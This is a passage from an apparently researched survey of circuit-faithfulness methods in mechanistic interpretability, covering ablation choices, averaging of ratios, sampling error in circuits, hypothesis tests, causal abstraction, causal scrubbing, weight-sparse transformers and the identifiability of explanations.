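| --- | --- |
| Ablate the edges outside the circuit, not the heads | Substantially higher |
| Insert activations from single three-name prompts, not averages | Lower |
| Treat all token positions alike, not only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more three-name prompts | Higher |
| Test "John and Mary … John" instead of "Mary and John … John" | Higher |
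| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of heads and connections, but they tested it by ablating heads, which leaves every connection between the circuit's heads in place, including those outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues ran the version of the test that best matches the hypothesis, ablating edges and keeping each head's specified token positions. The median score rose well above 100%, making the circuit look less like the model. The extra connections must therefore have lowered the logit difference on balance.

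Resampling activations gave lower faithfulness scores than averaging them, and the difference was statistically significant for heads (p = 0.00001) but not for edges. An average over one prompt is just a resampled activation, so averaging over a few prompts falls between the two methods. This fits the finding that scores rose as the dataset used for the averages grew.

Another circuit, from Pythia-2.8B, shows that resampling does more than delete information. The model has to say whether a famous athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. With everything mean-ablated, its accuracy is about 33%, which is chance. With everything resampled, its accuracy is 0%, because each counterfactual prompt names an athlete from a different sport and the inserted activations push the model towards that sport. The proposed circuit also scores 0% under resampling. (The researchers who proposed it wanted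 to locate the step where the model recalls the sport, not to find a complete circuit, so this doesn't refute them.)

### Averages of ratios and ratios of averages

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit difference over all prompts, once for the circuit and once for the model, and then divided. One could also divide on each prompt and average the percentages. An invented example with two prompts shows how far apart the results can be:

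| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Circuit as a share of the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 300% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2.25 | 187.5% |

The ratio of the averages is 2.25/2.25, or 100%, while the average of the ratios is 187.5%. The first figure is a weighted average of the same two percentages, with weights proportional to the full model's logit difference:

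(4 × 75% + 0.5 × 300%) / 4.5 = 100%

Prompts on which the model has almost no preference therefore have little effect on a ratio of averages. In an average of ratios, they get the same weight as any other prompt and can produce very large percentages. If the model's logit difference on the second prompt were 0.01 and the circuit's were 1.01, that prompt would score 10,100%.

Miller and colleagues found IOI prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) attributes such outliers mainly to small denominators. In its study of circuits for individual prompts in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, extreme scores usually occurred where the total effect, which is the denominator, was close to zero. The absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. The paper concludes that the variation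 between prompts is largely harmless.

That is convincing for the outliers, but less so for the rest of the spread. Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of the IOI prompts alone could span up to 50 percentage points. A ratio of averages can also hide errors that cancel out. In the example above, the circuit is off by 1 on both prompts, in opposite directions, and still scores 100%. Reporting the average absolute gap, which is 1 here, would reveal these errors.

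### The counterfactual prompt as part of the task

Under resample ablation, the components outside the circuit still carry the information that the clean and counterfactual prompts share, so the circuit only has to explain the difference between them. Changing the counterfactual prompt therefore changes what the circuit must explain.

Miller and colleagues use a compiled Tracr model to show that the edges a circuit needs can depend on the ablation. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the input "y, x, z, x" the outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.333 and 0.5. One edge carries information about position from the input to an attention head. This information doesn't depend on the characters, so replacing the edge's activation with one from another input changes nothing, and a circuit tested by resampling can leave the edge out. Zero ablation destroys the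 position information, so a circuit tested that way must include the edge.

Mixing ablations had already caused confusion. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* tested three search methods on two Tracr models and used the zero-ablation circuits as the correct answers, although the methods relied on resampling. None of them fully recovered those circuits. Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuits as the correct answers instead and adapted all three methods to work on edges, after which all three scored perfectly.

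In the IOI task, the choice of ablation similarly affects what is tested. To complete "John gave a drink to", a model has to predict that a name comes next and then which name. Prompts with three unrelated names also call for a name, so ablating with averages from them preserves the first step and tests only the second, while zero ablation tests both. Averages over ordinary web text would also remove most of the cue that a name comes next, so the term "mean ablation" doesn't specify a task unless the researcher names the dataset.

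The size of the change to the input matters too. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, created counterfactuals by adding random noise to the word embeddings, at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. In GPT-2 small, their search method selected different components at different noise strengths. The overlap between circuits varied most at a strength of about 0.2.

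### Prompts that seem to belong to one task

Researchers often mix several sentence templates in one dataset and look for a single circuit. Wu and colleagues instead found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Since a task can be worded in endless ways, Wu and colleagues suspect that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable.

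In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) found less complete separation between circuits for variants of the same task. They made 32 variants of four tasks, found a circuit for each variant, and tested it on related variants in up to three models. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it scored worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling error could explain. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. Most variants therefore seem to share part of a mechanism.

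A circuit's faithfulness score can still fall a lot on prompts that differ from those used to find it. In one task, the model reads a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to say what a given box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found with questions about the first item scored 0.93 on such questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth item. Collecting more questions about the first item would make the 0.93 more precise but wouldn't reveal the drop.

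### Activations the model never produces

Ablation can put a model into a state that no prompt would produce. Even resample ablation can do this, because it combines activations from two different runs.

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that swapping neurons' values between natural activations can produce an activation outside the natural set, unless that set contains every combination of values the neurons can take individually. Among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the neurons' axes meets that condition. Suppose, for example, that a layer has two neurons and its natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the disc, but taking the first neuron's value from (1, 0) and the second's from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside it, 1.41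 from the centre.

Grant and colleagues also measured how far three kinds of intervention move activations in language models away from natural ones. The first adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation. The second replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns a subspace that carries a chosen variable and swaps only the values in that subspace. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the least average movement needed to turn one set of points into another. For all three interventions, the distance between natural and altered activations was greater than the distance between comparable sets of natural activations. They did not test ablating a circuit's complement, which changes many more activations at once.

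An unnatural activation is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore what is unusual about it. It is misleading if it activates a "hidden pathway", a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a network that takes four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and chooses class A if its score is positive. One of its three hidden units computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

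The average difference between class A and class B activations is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to a class B activation flips the decision:

| Activation | This unit's output | Total score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class A, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Class B plus the difference, (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The intervention produces the expected answer, but the whole score comes from a unit that is never active on natural inputs. A researcher who saw only the output would wrongly conclude that the intervention had used the network's normal mechanism.

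As a remedy, they propose adding a counterfactual latent loss to DAS training, which penalises the distance between the altered activation and the average of natural activations that have the intended values of the variables. In a small synthetic network, training on this loss instead of the usual one reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the interventions still produced the intended output over 99% of the time. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, adding the loss with a small weight also reduced the distance without reducing accuracy.

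The remedy has limited relevance to faithfulness scores because it applies to trained interventions, and ordinary ablations aren't trained. It also reduces both harmful and harmless divergence, and Grant and colleagues had no general way to tell them apart.

An intervention's distance from natural activations is a poor guide to whether it works through a hidden pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models, so they knew which interventions used one. Among interventions that gave the expected answer on a pronoun task, those that used a planted pathway were often closer to natural activations than those that didn't. In all four models, two standard distance measures did worse than chance at identifying the interventions that used a planted pathway.

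Liu and Chen had more success with a test that forced every neuron in the later layers to stay within its normal range and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. In models without planted pathways, no successful patch of a complete residual stream vector depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range.

This is reassuring about ordinary activation patching at a single position. But while the test detected 80% to 94% of the planted cases in which neurons left their normal range, it detected at most 2.6% of those in which each neuron's value was normal and only the combination was unusual. Replacing a large complement's activations with those from another prompt could easily create unusual combinations, so the objection still applies to faithfulness scores.

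### Sampling error in the score of a fixed circuit

Once a researcher has settled on a circuit, an ablation, a metric and a distribution of prompts, there is a single true score, and an experiment on n prompts estimates it. Let f be the full model's metric on one prompt and c the circuit's, both measured from the fully ablated baseline. If F is the ratio of their averages, its standard error is approximately

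(standard deviation of c − F·f) / (√n × average of f)

With a standard deviation of 2, an average f of 3.5 and 100 prompts, the score's standard error is 2/(10 × 3.5), or about 6 percentage points. With 10,000 prompts it falls to 0.6 points. If the average f is 0.2, however, 100 prompts give a standard error of 100 points, which makes the score useless.

A bootstrap estimates, without a formula, how much a faithfulness score varies with the sample of prompts. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the original prompts, with replacement, recomputes the score, and repeats this many times. Rai and colleagues used bootstraps to set the noise level for their comparisons between variants.

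### Sampling error in the circuit itself

A search method can also find a different circuit when it is run on a new sample of prompts. Méloux and colleagues examined this for IOI, subject-verb agreement and completing a date with a later year. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, one of them instruction-tuned.

They began with exact patching, so that approximation errors could not affect the results. For every edge in GPT-2 small and every IOI prompt in their dataset, they computed Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a), the noising effect with its sign reversed. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the size of its mean. Repeating the same patch on the same pair of prompts gives the same result, so this spread comes from differences between prompts, not measurement noise.

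The average can still be accurate despite this spread. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the standard error over 100 prompts is only 5% of the mean. But edge attribution patching, the gradient-based approximation, produced a much larger relative spread, with standard deviations that often exceeded the mean. In those cases, the standard error over 100 prompts is more than 10% of the mean.

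Selecting edges with a threshold then turns small errors into changes in the circuit. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and an edge has a true average effect of 0.102, with a standard error of 0.005. In about a third of samples, its estimate will fall below the threshold and the edge will drop out of the circuit.

To see how much circuits vary, Méloux and colleagues repeated the entire search, using attribution patching with integrated gradients, on 100 bootstrap samples, and also on newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. They measured the similarity of two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges they share divided by the number found in at least one of them. The circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

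| How the data changed | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bootstrap samples | 0.56 | 44% |
| Newly generated datasets | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

If two circuits have 100 edges each, a Jaccard index of 0.56 means they share 72 edges, and 0.79 means they share 88.

The differences between the rows are hard to interpret. A bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing a new dataset of the same size, so the first two rows should be similar if nothing else changed. The last row also leaves out subject-verb agreement, because the researchers did not paraphrase those prompts. The table is good evidence that circuits vary, but weaker evidence that rewording a prompt matters less than resampling.

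Changing the settings of the search could alter the circuit even more. For IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one method's circuit had a Jaccard index of 0.07 with the most typical circuit. However, the seven circuits in this comparison had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts. The comparison therefore shows that the search can fail badly with ordinary settings, but not that several very different circuits are all faithful.

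Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average Jaccard index and the relative spread of the circuit error across bootstrap samples. They also recommend justifying the settings, testing alternatives, and using more than one counterfactual. Their exact measurements cover only one model and one task. The Jaccard index also treats crucial and marginal edges the same, so circuits that appear unstable could share a stable core.

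Some of the instability comes from the estimator and can be reduced. Attribution patching with integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient between the two inputs by the component's total change, but the component may change unevenly along the way. Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, instead multiplies the gradient at each step by the change at that step. If an activation rises by 0.1 while the gradient is 5 and then by 0.9 while the gradient is 1, the older method multiplies the average gradient of 3 by the total change of 1 and gets 3, while CEAP gets 5 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.4. In tests on separate samples of 1,000 prompts, the circuits CEAP found on different samples overlapped at least as much as the older method's, and often more, with similar faithfulness.

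Another approach is to keep only edges whose scores are reliably above a threshold, as Nikankin and colleagues do with bootstrap samples. But their confidence interval divides the spread of scores across bootstrap samples by the square root of the number of those samples, so it gets narrower with more bootstrap samples even though they add no new data. The spread without this division is a better measure of how much an edge's score would change with new prompts.

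### Hypothesis tests for circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the ideal properties of a circuit into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Two came from Tracr models, where the correct circuit is known. The other four were the IOI circuit, a "greater-than" circuit that completes a date with a later year, an "induction" circuit that repeats earlier text, and a "docstring" circuit that completes variable names in the documentation of Python functions. The induction and docstring circuits came from small transformers.

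In the three strictest tests, the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, so a circuit passes if the data do not reject it.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Circuits that passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equivalence | On a random prompt, the circuit has a 40% to 60% chance of outperforming the model | Both Tracr circuits |
| Independence | With the circuit ablated, the remaining performance is statistically independent of the full model's | Both Tracr circuits, induction |
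| Minimality | Removing any edge of the circuit changes its score more than removing at least 90% of randomly added edges | Both Tracr circuits, induction, docstring |

The IOI and greater-than circuits failed all three tests. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit and about half of those from the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

The equivalence test measures how often the circuit does better than the model, not by how much, so it can fail a nearly perfect circuit. A circuit that recovers exactly 99% of the logit difference on every prompt never does better than the model, so it fails. The circuit in the two-prompt example, which is 1 too low on one prompt and 1 too high on the other, does better half the time, so its result is consistent with the null hypothesis.

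Passing a test with few prompts is also weak evidence, because a small sample may not be enough to reject a false hypothesis. Shi and colleagues did not study how often this happens in the equivalence and independence tests.

Two milder tests compare a circuit with random ones, and a circuit passes these tests if the data reject the null hypothesis. For sufficiency, the null hypothesis is that the circuit beats fewer than 90% of random circuits on faithfulness. The induction and docstring circuits passed against random circuits with 30% of the model's edges, and the IOI and greater-than circuits passed even against those with 90%.

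A circuit passes the partial necessity test if we can reject the null hypothesis that ablating it does more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size in at most 90% of cases. All four non-Tracr circuits passed when the random circuits came from the circuit's complement, and all but the docstring circuit passed when they came from the whole model. The published circuits are therefore far from arbitrary, even though most fail the strict tests.

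These results also depended on the ablation method. For IOI and greater-than, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating only the circuit when the replacement activations came from counterfactual prompts, but not when they were zeros. A p-value accounts for sampling error under one method, but doesn't show whether the circuit would pass under another.

### What a comparable score has to state

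Two faithfulness scores are comparable only if the researchers measured the same quantity and reported how precisely they measured it. The table lists what defines the quantity, with Wang and colleagues' 87% as an example.

| Item | What to state | For the 87% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intervention | What the experimenter ablates, at which token positions, and with what values | Heads outside the circuit, and circuit heads outside their specified positions, set to averages from three-name prompts |
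| Granularity | The units of the circuit, whether the test ablates nodes or edges, and what stays intact | Attention heads as nodes, with all MLP layers intact |
| Metric | The measure of output, the baseline, and the order of averaging and dividing | Average logit difference of the circuit divided by that of the model, with a baseline of 0 |
| Prompt distribution | The templates, any filtering, and the source of the replacement activations | 15 templates with names in both orders, and matching templates for the averages |

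Researchers should report an uncertainty interval for the score of the fixed circuit. If an algorithm found the circuit, they should also report how much the circuit changes when they repeat the search on new samples. They should compute the score on prompts that were not used in the search, since a circuit may fit chance features of the sample used to find it.

Some of these choices follow from the claim being tested. Miller and colleagues argue that a circuit described as a set of edges should be tested by ablating edges, and that one with specified token positions should be tested at those positions. Other choices, such as whether to use mean or resample ablation, depend on what the researcher wants the circuit to explain. When two published scores differ on any of these points, a fair comparison requires retesting both circuits with the same method and prompts.

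## Does a faithful circuit show how the model computes its answer?

A high faithfulness score is evidence that certain components are responsible for a behaviour. Wang and colleagues also claimed that their 26 heads work by eliminating the repeated name, but the score of 87% depends only on the logits after ablation. The score would be the same if the heads produced those logits with a different algorithm.

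### One circuit, two algorithms

Suppose a model has to decide whether two inputs, p and q, are different. Each is 0 or 1. The proposed circuit has two components, M₁ and M₂, which both read both inputs, and the output reads only M₁ and M₂. At least two algorithms fit this diagram:

| Algorithm | M₁ | M₂ | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either-not-both | p OR q | p AND q | M₁ AND NOT M₂ |
| One-sided | p AND NOT q | q AND NOT p | M₁ OR M₂ |

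Both algorithms give the right answer for all four inputs. If nothing outside the circuit affects the output, ablating the rest of the model changes nothing, so the faithfulness score is 1 whichever algorithm the model runs. Completeness doesn't distinguish them either, since ablating the circuit destroys the behaviour in both cases.

Researchers can distinguish the two algorithms by patching a single component. They run the model on p = 1, q = 0 and overwrite M₁ with its activation from p = 1, q = 1. In the either-not-both algorithm, M₁ is 1 for both inputs, so the output stays at 1. In the one-sided algorithm, M₁ drops from 1 to 0, and so does the output. This is an ordinary noising run, except that the researchers have worked out beforehand what output each algorithm would give.

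### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, develop this kind of comparison into a general theory. In their worked example, a network receives two pairs of shapes and has to output "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The high-level causal model is the obvious algorithm for this task. It has two intermediate variables, Y₁ for whether the first pair matches and Y₂ for whether the second does, and it outputs "true" if they are equal.

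An alignment links the algorithm to the network by assigning each variable its own set of neurons and specifying which activations correspond to which value. In the example, four neurons in the first hidden layer represent Y₁ and another four represent Y₂. The alignment leaves out the next layer.

The experimenter then performs matching interventions on the algorithm and the network, called interchange interventions. Each one needs a base input and a source input:

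| Run of the algorithm | Shapes | Y₁ | Y₂ | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square | true | false | false |
| Source | square, pentagon, triangle, triangle | false | true | false |
| Base, with Y₂ from the source | pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square | true | true | true |

The experimenter copies the activations of the four network neurons aligned with Y₂ from the source run into the base run. If the alignment is right, the network's output should also change to true. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such interventions for which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

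Each of the four positions holds one of three shapes, so there are 81 possible inputs. That gives 6,561 combinations of base and source for patching each variable, and 531,441 ways to patch both variables from separate sources. Geiger and colleagues set this network's weights by hand to implement the algorithm, and the network and the algorithm agree in every case.

The same measure distinguishes the two algorithms for p and q. Suppose the model runs the one-sided algorithm. Patching M₁ or M₂ for every combination of base and source inputs gives 32 interventions. The one-sided algorithm correctly predicts all 32 outputs, while the either-not-both algorithm correctly predicts 20, an accuracy of 62.5%.

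In a trained network, nobody knows in advance which neurons to align with which variable, and one variable may be spread over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues also trained a network on the shapes task and found that they could not see the algorithm in its weights. Distributed alignment search (DAS) solved the problem by learning a rotation of the hidden vector so that separate parts of the rotated vector matched Y₁ and Y₂.

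### Mediation and ablation as special cases

Geiger and colleagues show that mediation analysis is a causal abstraction with a simple high-level model. This model merges the whole input into one variable X, the component into Z and the output into Y, and ignores everything else. The chain X → Z → Y is a correct abstraction if the component's indirect effect equals the total effect. If part of the effect bypasses the component, the high-level model must also include an arrow from X to Y. Activation patching with another input's activations is an interchange intervention on the network, and path patching is a nested series of such interventions.

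For ablation, the high-level model again has three variables, but Z is now a switch that is on when the experimenter has performed the ablation. X and Z both point to Y. In a faithfulness test, turning the switch on ablates the complement, and the behaviour should persist. No variable in this model represents anything the circuit computes, so a perfect score is compatible with either algorithm for p and q.

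Causal abstraction adds a prediction for every intervention, including those that should have no effect. If the first pair is two pentagons in the base input and two squares in the source, Y₁ is true in both, so patching it should leave the output unchanged. A mediation study would record an effect of zero for this pair of inputs, while a test of the algorithm would count the unchanged output as a successful prediction.

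Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so Geiger and colleagues also define approximate abstraction, which scores how closely the two match. The score depends on the researcher's choice of similarity measure, distribution of interventions and summary statistic. Geiger and colleagues treat the logit-difference scores of circuit studies as versions of this measure. The same choices affect both interchange intervention accuracy and faithfulness scores.

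### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 series of posts by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, introduced a method for testing a circuit together with a hypothesis about what each part does. Such a hypothesis implies that certain activations are interchangeable. If a head carries only the subject's number, for example, the model should do just as well after "The teacher" when the head's activation is replaced with the one from "The lawyer", because both subjects are singular.

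The procedure, as Geiger and colleagues formalise it, is:

1. Write down the algorithm and state which of its variables each component represents. The circuit consists of the connections that the algorithm uses.
2. Choose a prompt, start at the output and work backwards.
3. If a connection into a component is outside the circuit, replace its activation with one from a random prompt.
4. For the connections inside the circuit, draw another prompt at random from those that give the receiving component's variable the same value as before, and use activations from that prompt.
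5. Apply steps 3 and 4 to the components that supply those activations, using their new prompts, and continue back to the input tokens.
6. Compute the output, repeat for many prompts, and compare the performance with the intact model's.

In an ordinary faithfulness test, the circuit still processes the original prompt. Causal scrubbing intervenes on every connection in the network, so the circuit also loses any information that is irrelevant under the hypothesis.

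If all four inputs are equally likely, the model that runs the one-sided algorithm for p and q keeps 100% accuracy when scrubbed under the correct hypothesis. Under the either-not-both hypothesis, M₁ should be 1 for three of the four inputs, so when p and q differ, scrubbing takes M₁'s activation from any of those three. M₁ is actually 1 for only one of them. M₂ also has a one in three chance of being 1, so the probability that at least one of them is 1, making the output right, is 1 − (2/3)², or 5/9. When p and q are the same, the output is right with probability 2/3. The average accuracy is 61%, compared with 50% for guessing, although the ordinary faithfulness score is 1 under both hypotheses.

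A vague hypothesis can still pass. If it says only that M₁ and M₂ each carry the full values of p and q, scrubbing can replace an activation only with one from an identical input, so any model would score 100%. The test can reveal that the model uses information the hypothesis leaves out, but being specific doesn't raise a hypothesis's score. Geiger and colleagues note a related limit, which is that scrubbing uses the algorithm only to choose prompts and never intervenes on it. Scrubbing checks that the model's behaviour stays the same when it should, whereas interchange interventions also check that the behaviour changes as predicted.

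### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Few circuits in language models are simple enough for anyone to state the algorithm precisely. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), OpenAI researchers tried to train models with circuits that simple. They trained small transformers on Python code and, at every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

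For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could do the task with an average loss of 0.15, which is the loss of a model that always gives the right token a probability of 86%. They froze every node outside the circuit at its mean over the training data. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Ablating a circuit's few nodes severely damaged performance.

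One circuit of 12 nodes and 9 connections closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and a second neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the model predicts the closing mark.

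Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a second head applies a threshold to that average to detect a nested list. If this account is right, a long nested list should dilute the average, and the model should close it with only one bracket. The researchers tested this on the full model, and it made the predicted error, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence for an algorithm than a faithfulness score on the original prompts, because the account predicted an error that the researchers had not used to find the circuit. However, they chose to interpret circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day of work.

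Even these circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, which the researchers divide into two conditions. First, if two activations of a node supposedly mean the same thing, swapping them should not affect performance. To test this, they forced every node in a circuit to take one of two values. This worked for some tasks but not all, and some nodes, such as the one that tracks bracket depth, clearly had more than two meaningful levels.

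The second condition is that setting a supposedly irrelevant node to any value it takes on the training data should not affect the model's answer. Mean ablation tests only one value. In early experiments, the researchers found this condition alone much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

They nevertheless preferred mean ablation to activation patching, which had given them less complete circuits. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string, and continue with ".add" or "+=" accordingly. The two prompts in each pair differ in the variable's type but share its name, so a circuit that lacks the part that copies the name to the end of the prompt can pass under patching but not under mean ablation.

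Chan and colleagues objected that mean ablation, which replaces a node's activation with its average, can put a model into an unnatural state and affect its performance unpredictably. The OpenAI researchers answer that this matters only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant nodes, in which case the unnatural state should hurt performance much more often than it helps. If they are right, mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is.

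Testing a circuit with mean ablation is reasonable if the circuit was chosen in advance. It is less so here, because the search looked for circuits with a low loss under mean ablation and so could favour those that benefit from the averages. The researchers also rescaled and shifted each circuit's final logits to improve its loss, and they were unsure whether this is justified in general. Their scores show that a circuit can do the task, but not that it reproduces the full model's outputs.

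Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so the researchers don't expect to train frontier models this way. Instead, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with maps called bridges that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce a single mark after a double one. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

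### Can several explanations pass the same tests?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual criteria single out one explanation. They call such an explanation identifiable, a term statisticians use for model parameters that the data determine uniquely. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to decide whether two inputs, p and q, differ (XOR). It was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

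They searched in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they ran each circuit without the rest of the network and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then tried to interpret every neuron in those circuits as a logic gate. For example, a neuron's activation might be 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when they differ, and 2 when both are 1. A cut-off between 0 and 1 makes the neuron an OR gate, and one between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. Either interpretation is valid if the later neurons can be interpreted consistently with it. The 85 circuits averaged 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

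The algorithm-first search started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched their intermediate variables. It found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm. More data would reduce the sampling variation in circuits for language models, but it would not settle which algorithm this model uses, because the task has only four basic inputs.

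As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its final layers. This is weak evidence about larger networks, because the part they searched was as small as the XOR network.

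The totals combine serious disagreements with minor ones. Two circuits count as different even if they differ only by a connection that does nothing. If one layer computes a variable and the next passes it on unchanged, an alignment with either layer is correct, but Méloux and colleagues count the two as incompatible. Other circuits may run in parallel, and the circuit-first search counted them as competing explanations because it did not test for completeness. Two different algorithms passed every interchange intervention, which is the most troubling result because interchange interventions are supposed to distinguish algorithms.

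Méloux and colleagues discuss several possible replies:

- **Uniqueness may not matter.** An explanation can be useful if it lets people predict and control the model. Defenders of DAS gave a similar answer to critics who argued that its interventions can work through hidden pathways.
- **The criteria could be stricter.** Preferring the smallest circuit did not leave a single explanation in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues see more promise in a fuller use of causal abstraction, which would have to account for all of the network's states and justify leaving components out.
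- **Several kinds of evidence could be combined.** An explanation that passes many different tests is more trustworthy than one that does well on a single score.
- **Uniqueness may be impossible.** Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that describe the world differently and make identical predictions.

They also acknowledge that large language models may behave differently from toy networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

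### Choosing the mediator

In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey published in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026, Mueller and colleagues mainly ask which units to study. They argue that methods have been hard to compare because most studies use their own evaluations and often don't define their basic units. Mediation analysis offers a common basis because researchers can measure the indirect effect of any unit, from one neuron to a whole layer, in the same way.

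The survey judges mediators by four criteria. A good mediator uses little of the network (sparsity), explains a wide range of inputs (generality), affects little besides the behaviour in question (selectivity) and stays true to the original model (faithfulness). The importance of each criterion depends on which of the survey's three goals applies: explaining a behaviour, testing a hypothesis about it, or finding where to edit the model.

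| Mediator | Strengths | Weaknesses | Main use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole layers, or their attention and MLP blocks | Few to search, cover many inputs | Hard to interpret, mix many concepts | Editing |
| Neurons and attention heads | Part of the original model, easy to list | Often respond to unrelated concepts | Editing |
| Single directions, such as sparse autoencoder features | Specific, often interpretable | Require training, may not reflect the model | Explaining |
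| Subspaces with several dimensions | Can capture a variable spread over many neurons | Require training, a hypothesis and matched prompts | Testing a hypothesis |

Effect size alone would be a poor criterion, because a whole layer's indirect effect always equals the total effect, whatever the layer computes.

For explaining behaviour, the survey recommends starting with directions such as sparse autoencoder features, partly because Marks and colleagues found small circuits made of these features. Arora and colleagues have since matched those circuits using MLP neurons. The best mediator may also be a kind that researchers rarely look for. For example, some models represent the days of the week as points around a circle in a two-dimensional subspace, which a search for single directions can't easily capture.

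To test a hypothesis about which variables a model uses, Mueller and colleagues recommend finding subspaces with methods like DAS and scoring them by interchange intervention accuracy. The researcher has to guess the right variables first. One team looked inside a transformer trained on the board game Othello for a record of which pieces were black and which were white, but a later study found that the model instead tracks which pieces belong to the player about to move and which to the opponent. A failed test doesn't show how the hypothesis was wrong, and a successful one can mislead because the method's training procedure may learn the variable instead of finding it in the model.

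The survey treats interchange intervention accuracy as one criterion among several, while Geiger and colleagues treat mediation as a special case of their theory. The two views are compatible. A researcher can compare mediators by their effects without having an algorithm in mind, but needs one to predict what each intervention should do.

Choosing a mediator does not solve the problem that Méloux and colleagues found, because their conflicting explanations all used the neurons of the same network. The choice only explains why an account in terms of heads can differ from one in terms of features without contradicting it. Mueller and colleagues cite this work and accept that an ideal or identifiable solution may not exist. Requiring explanations to generalize could still narrow the options. XOR has no new inputs, apart from noisy ones, on which rival explanations might disagree, but a language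 model can be given endless new inputs, like the long lists that exposed the bracket-counting circuit.
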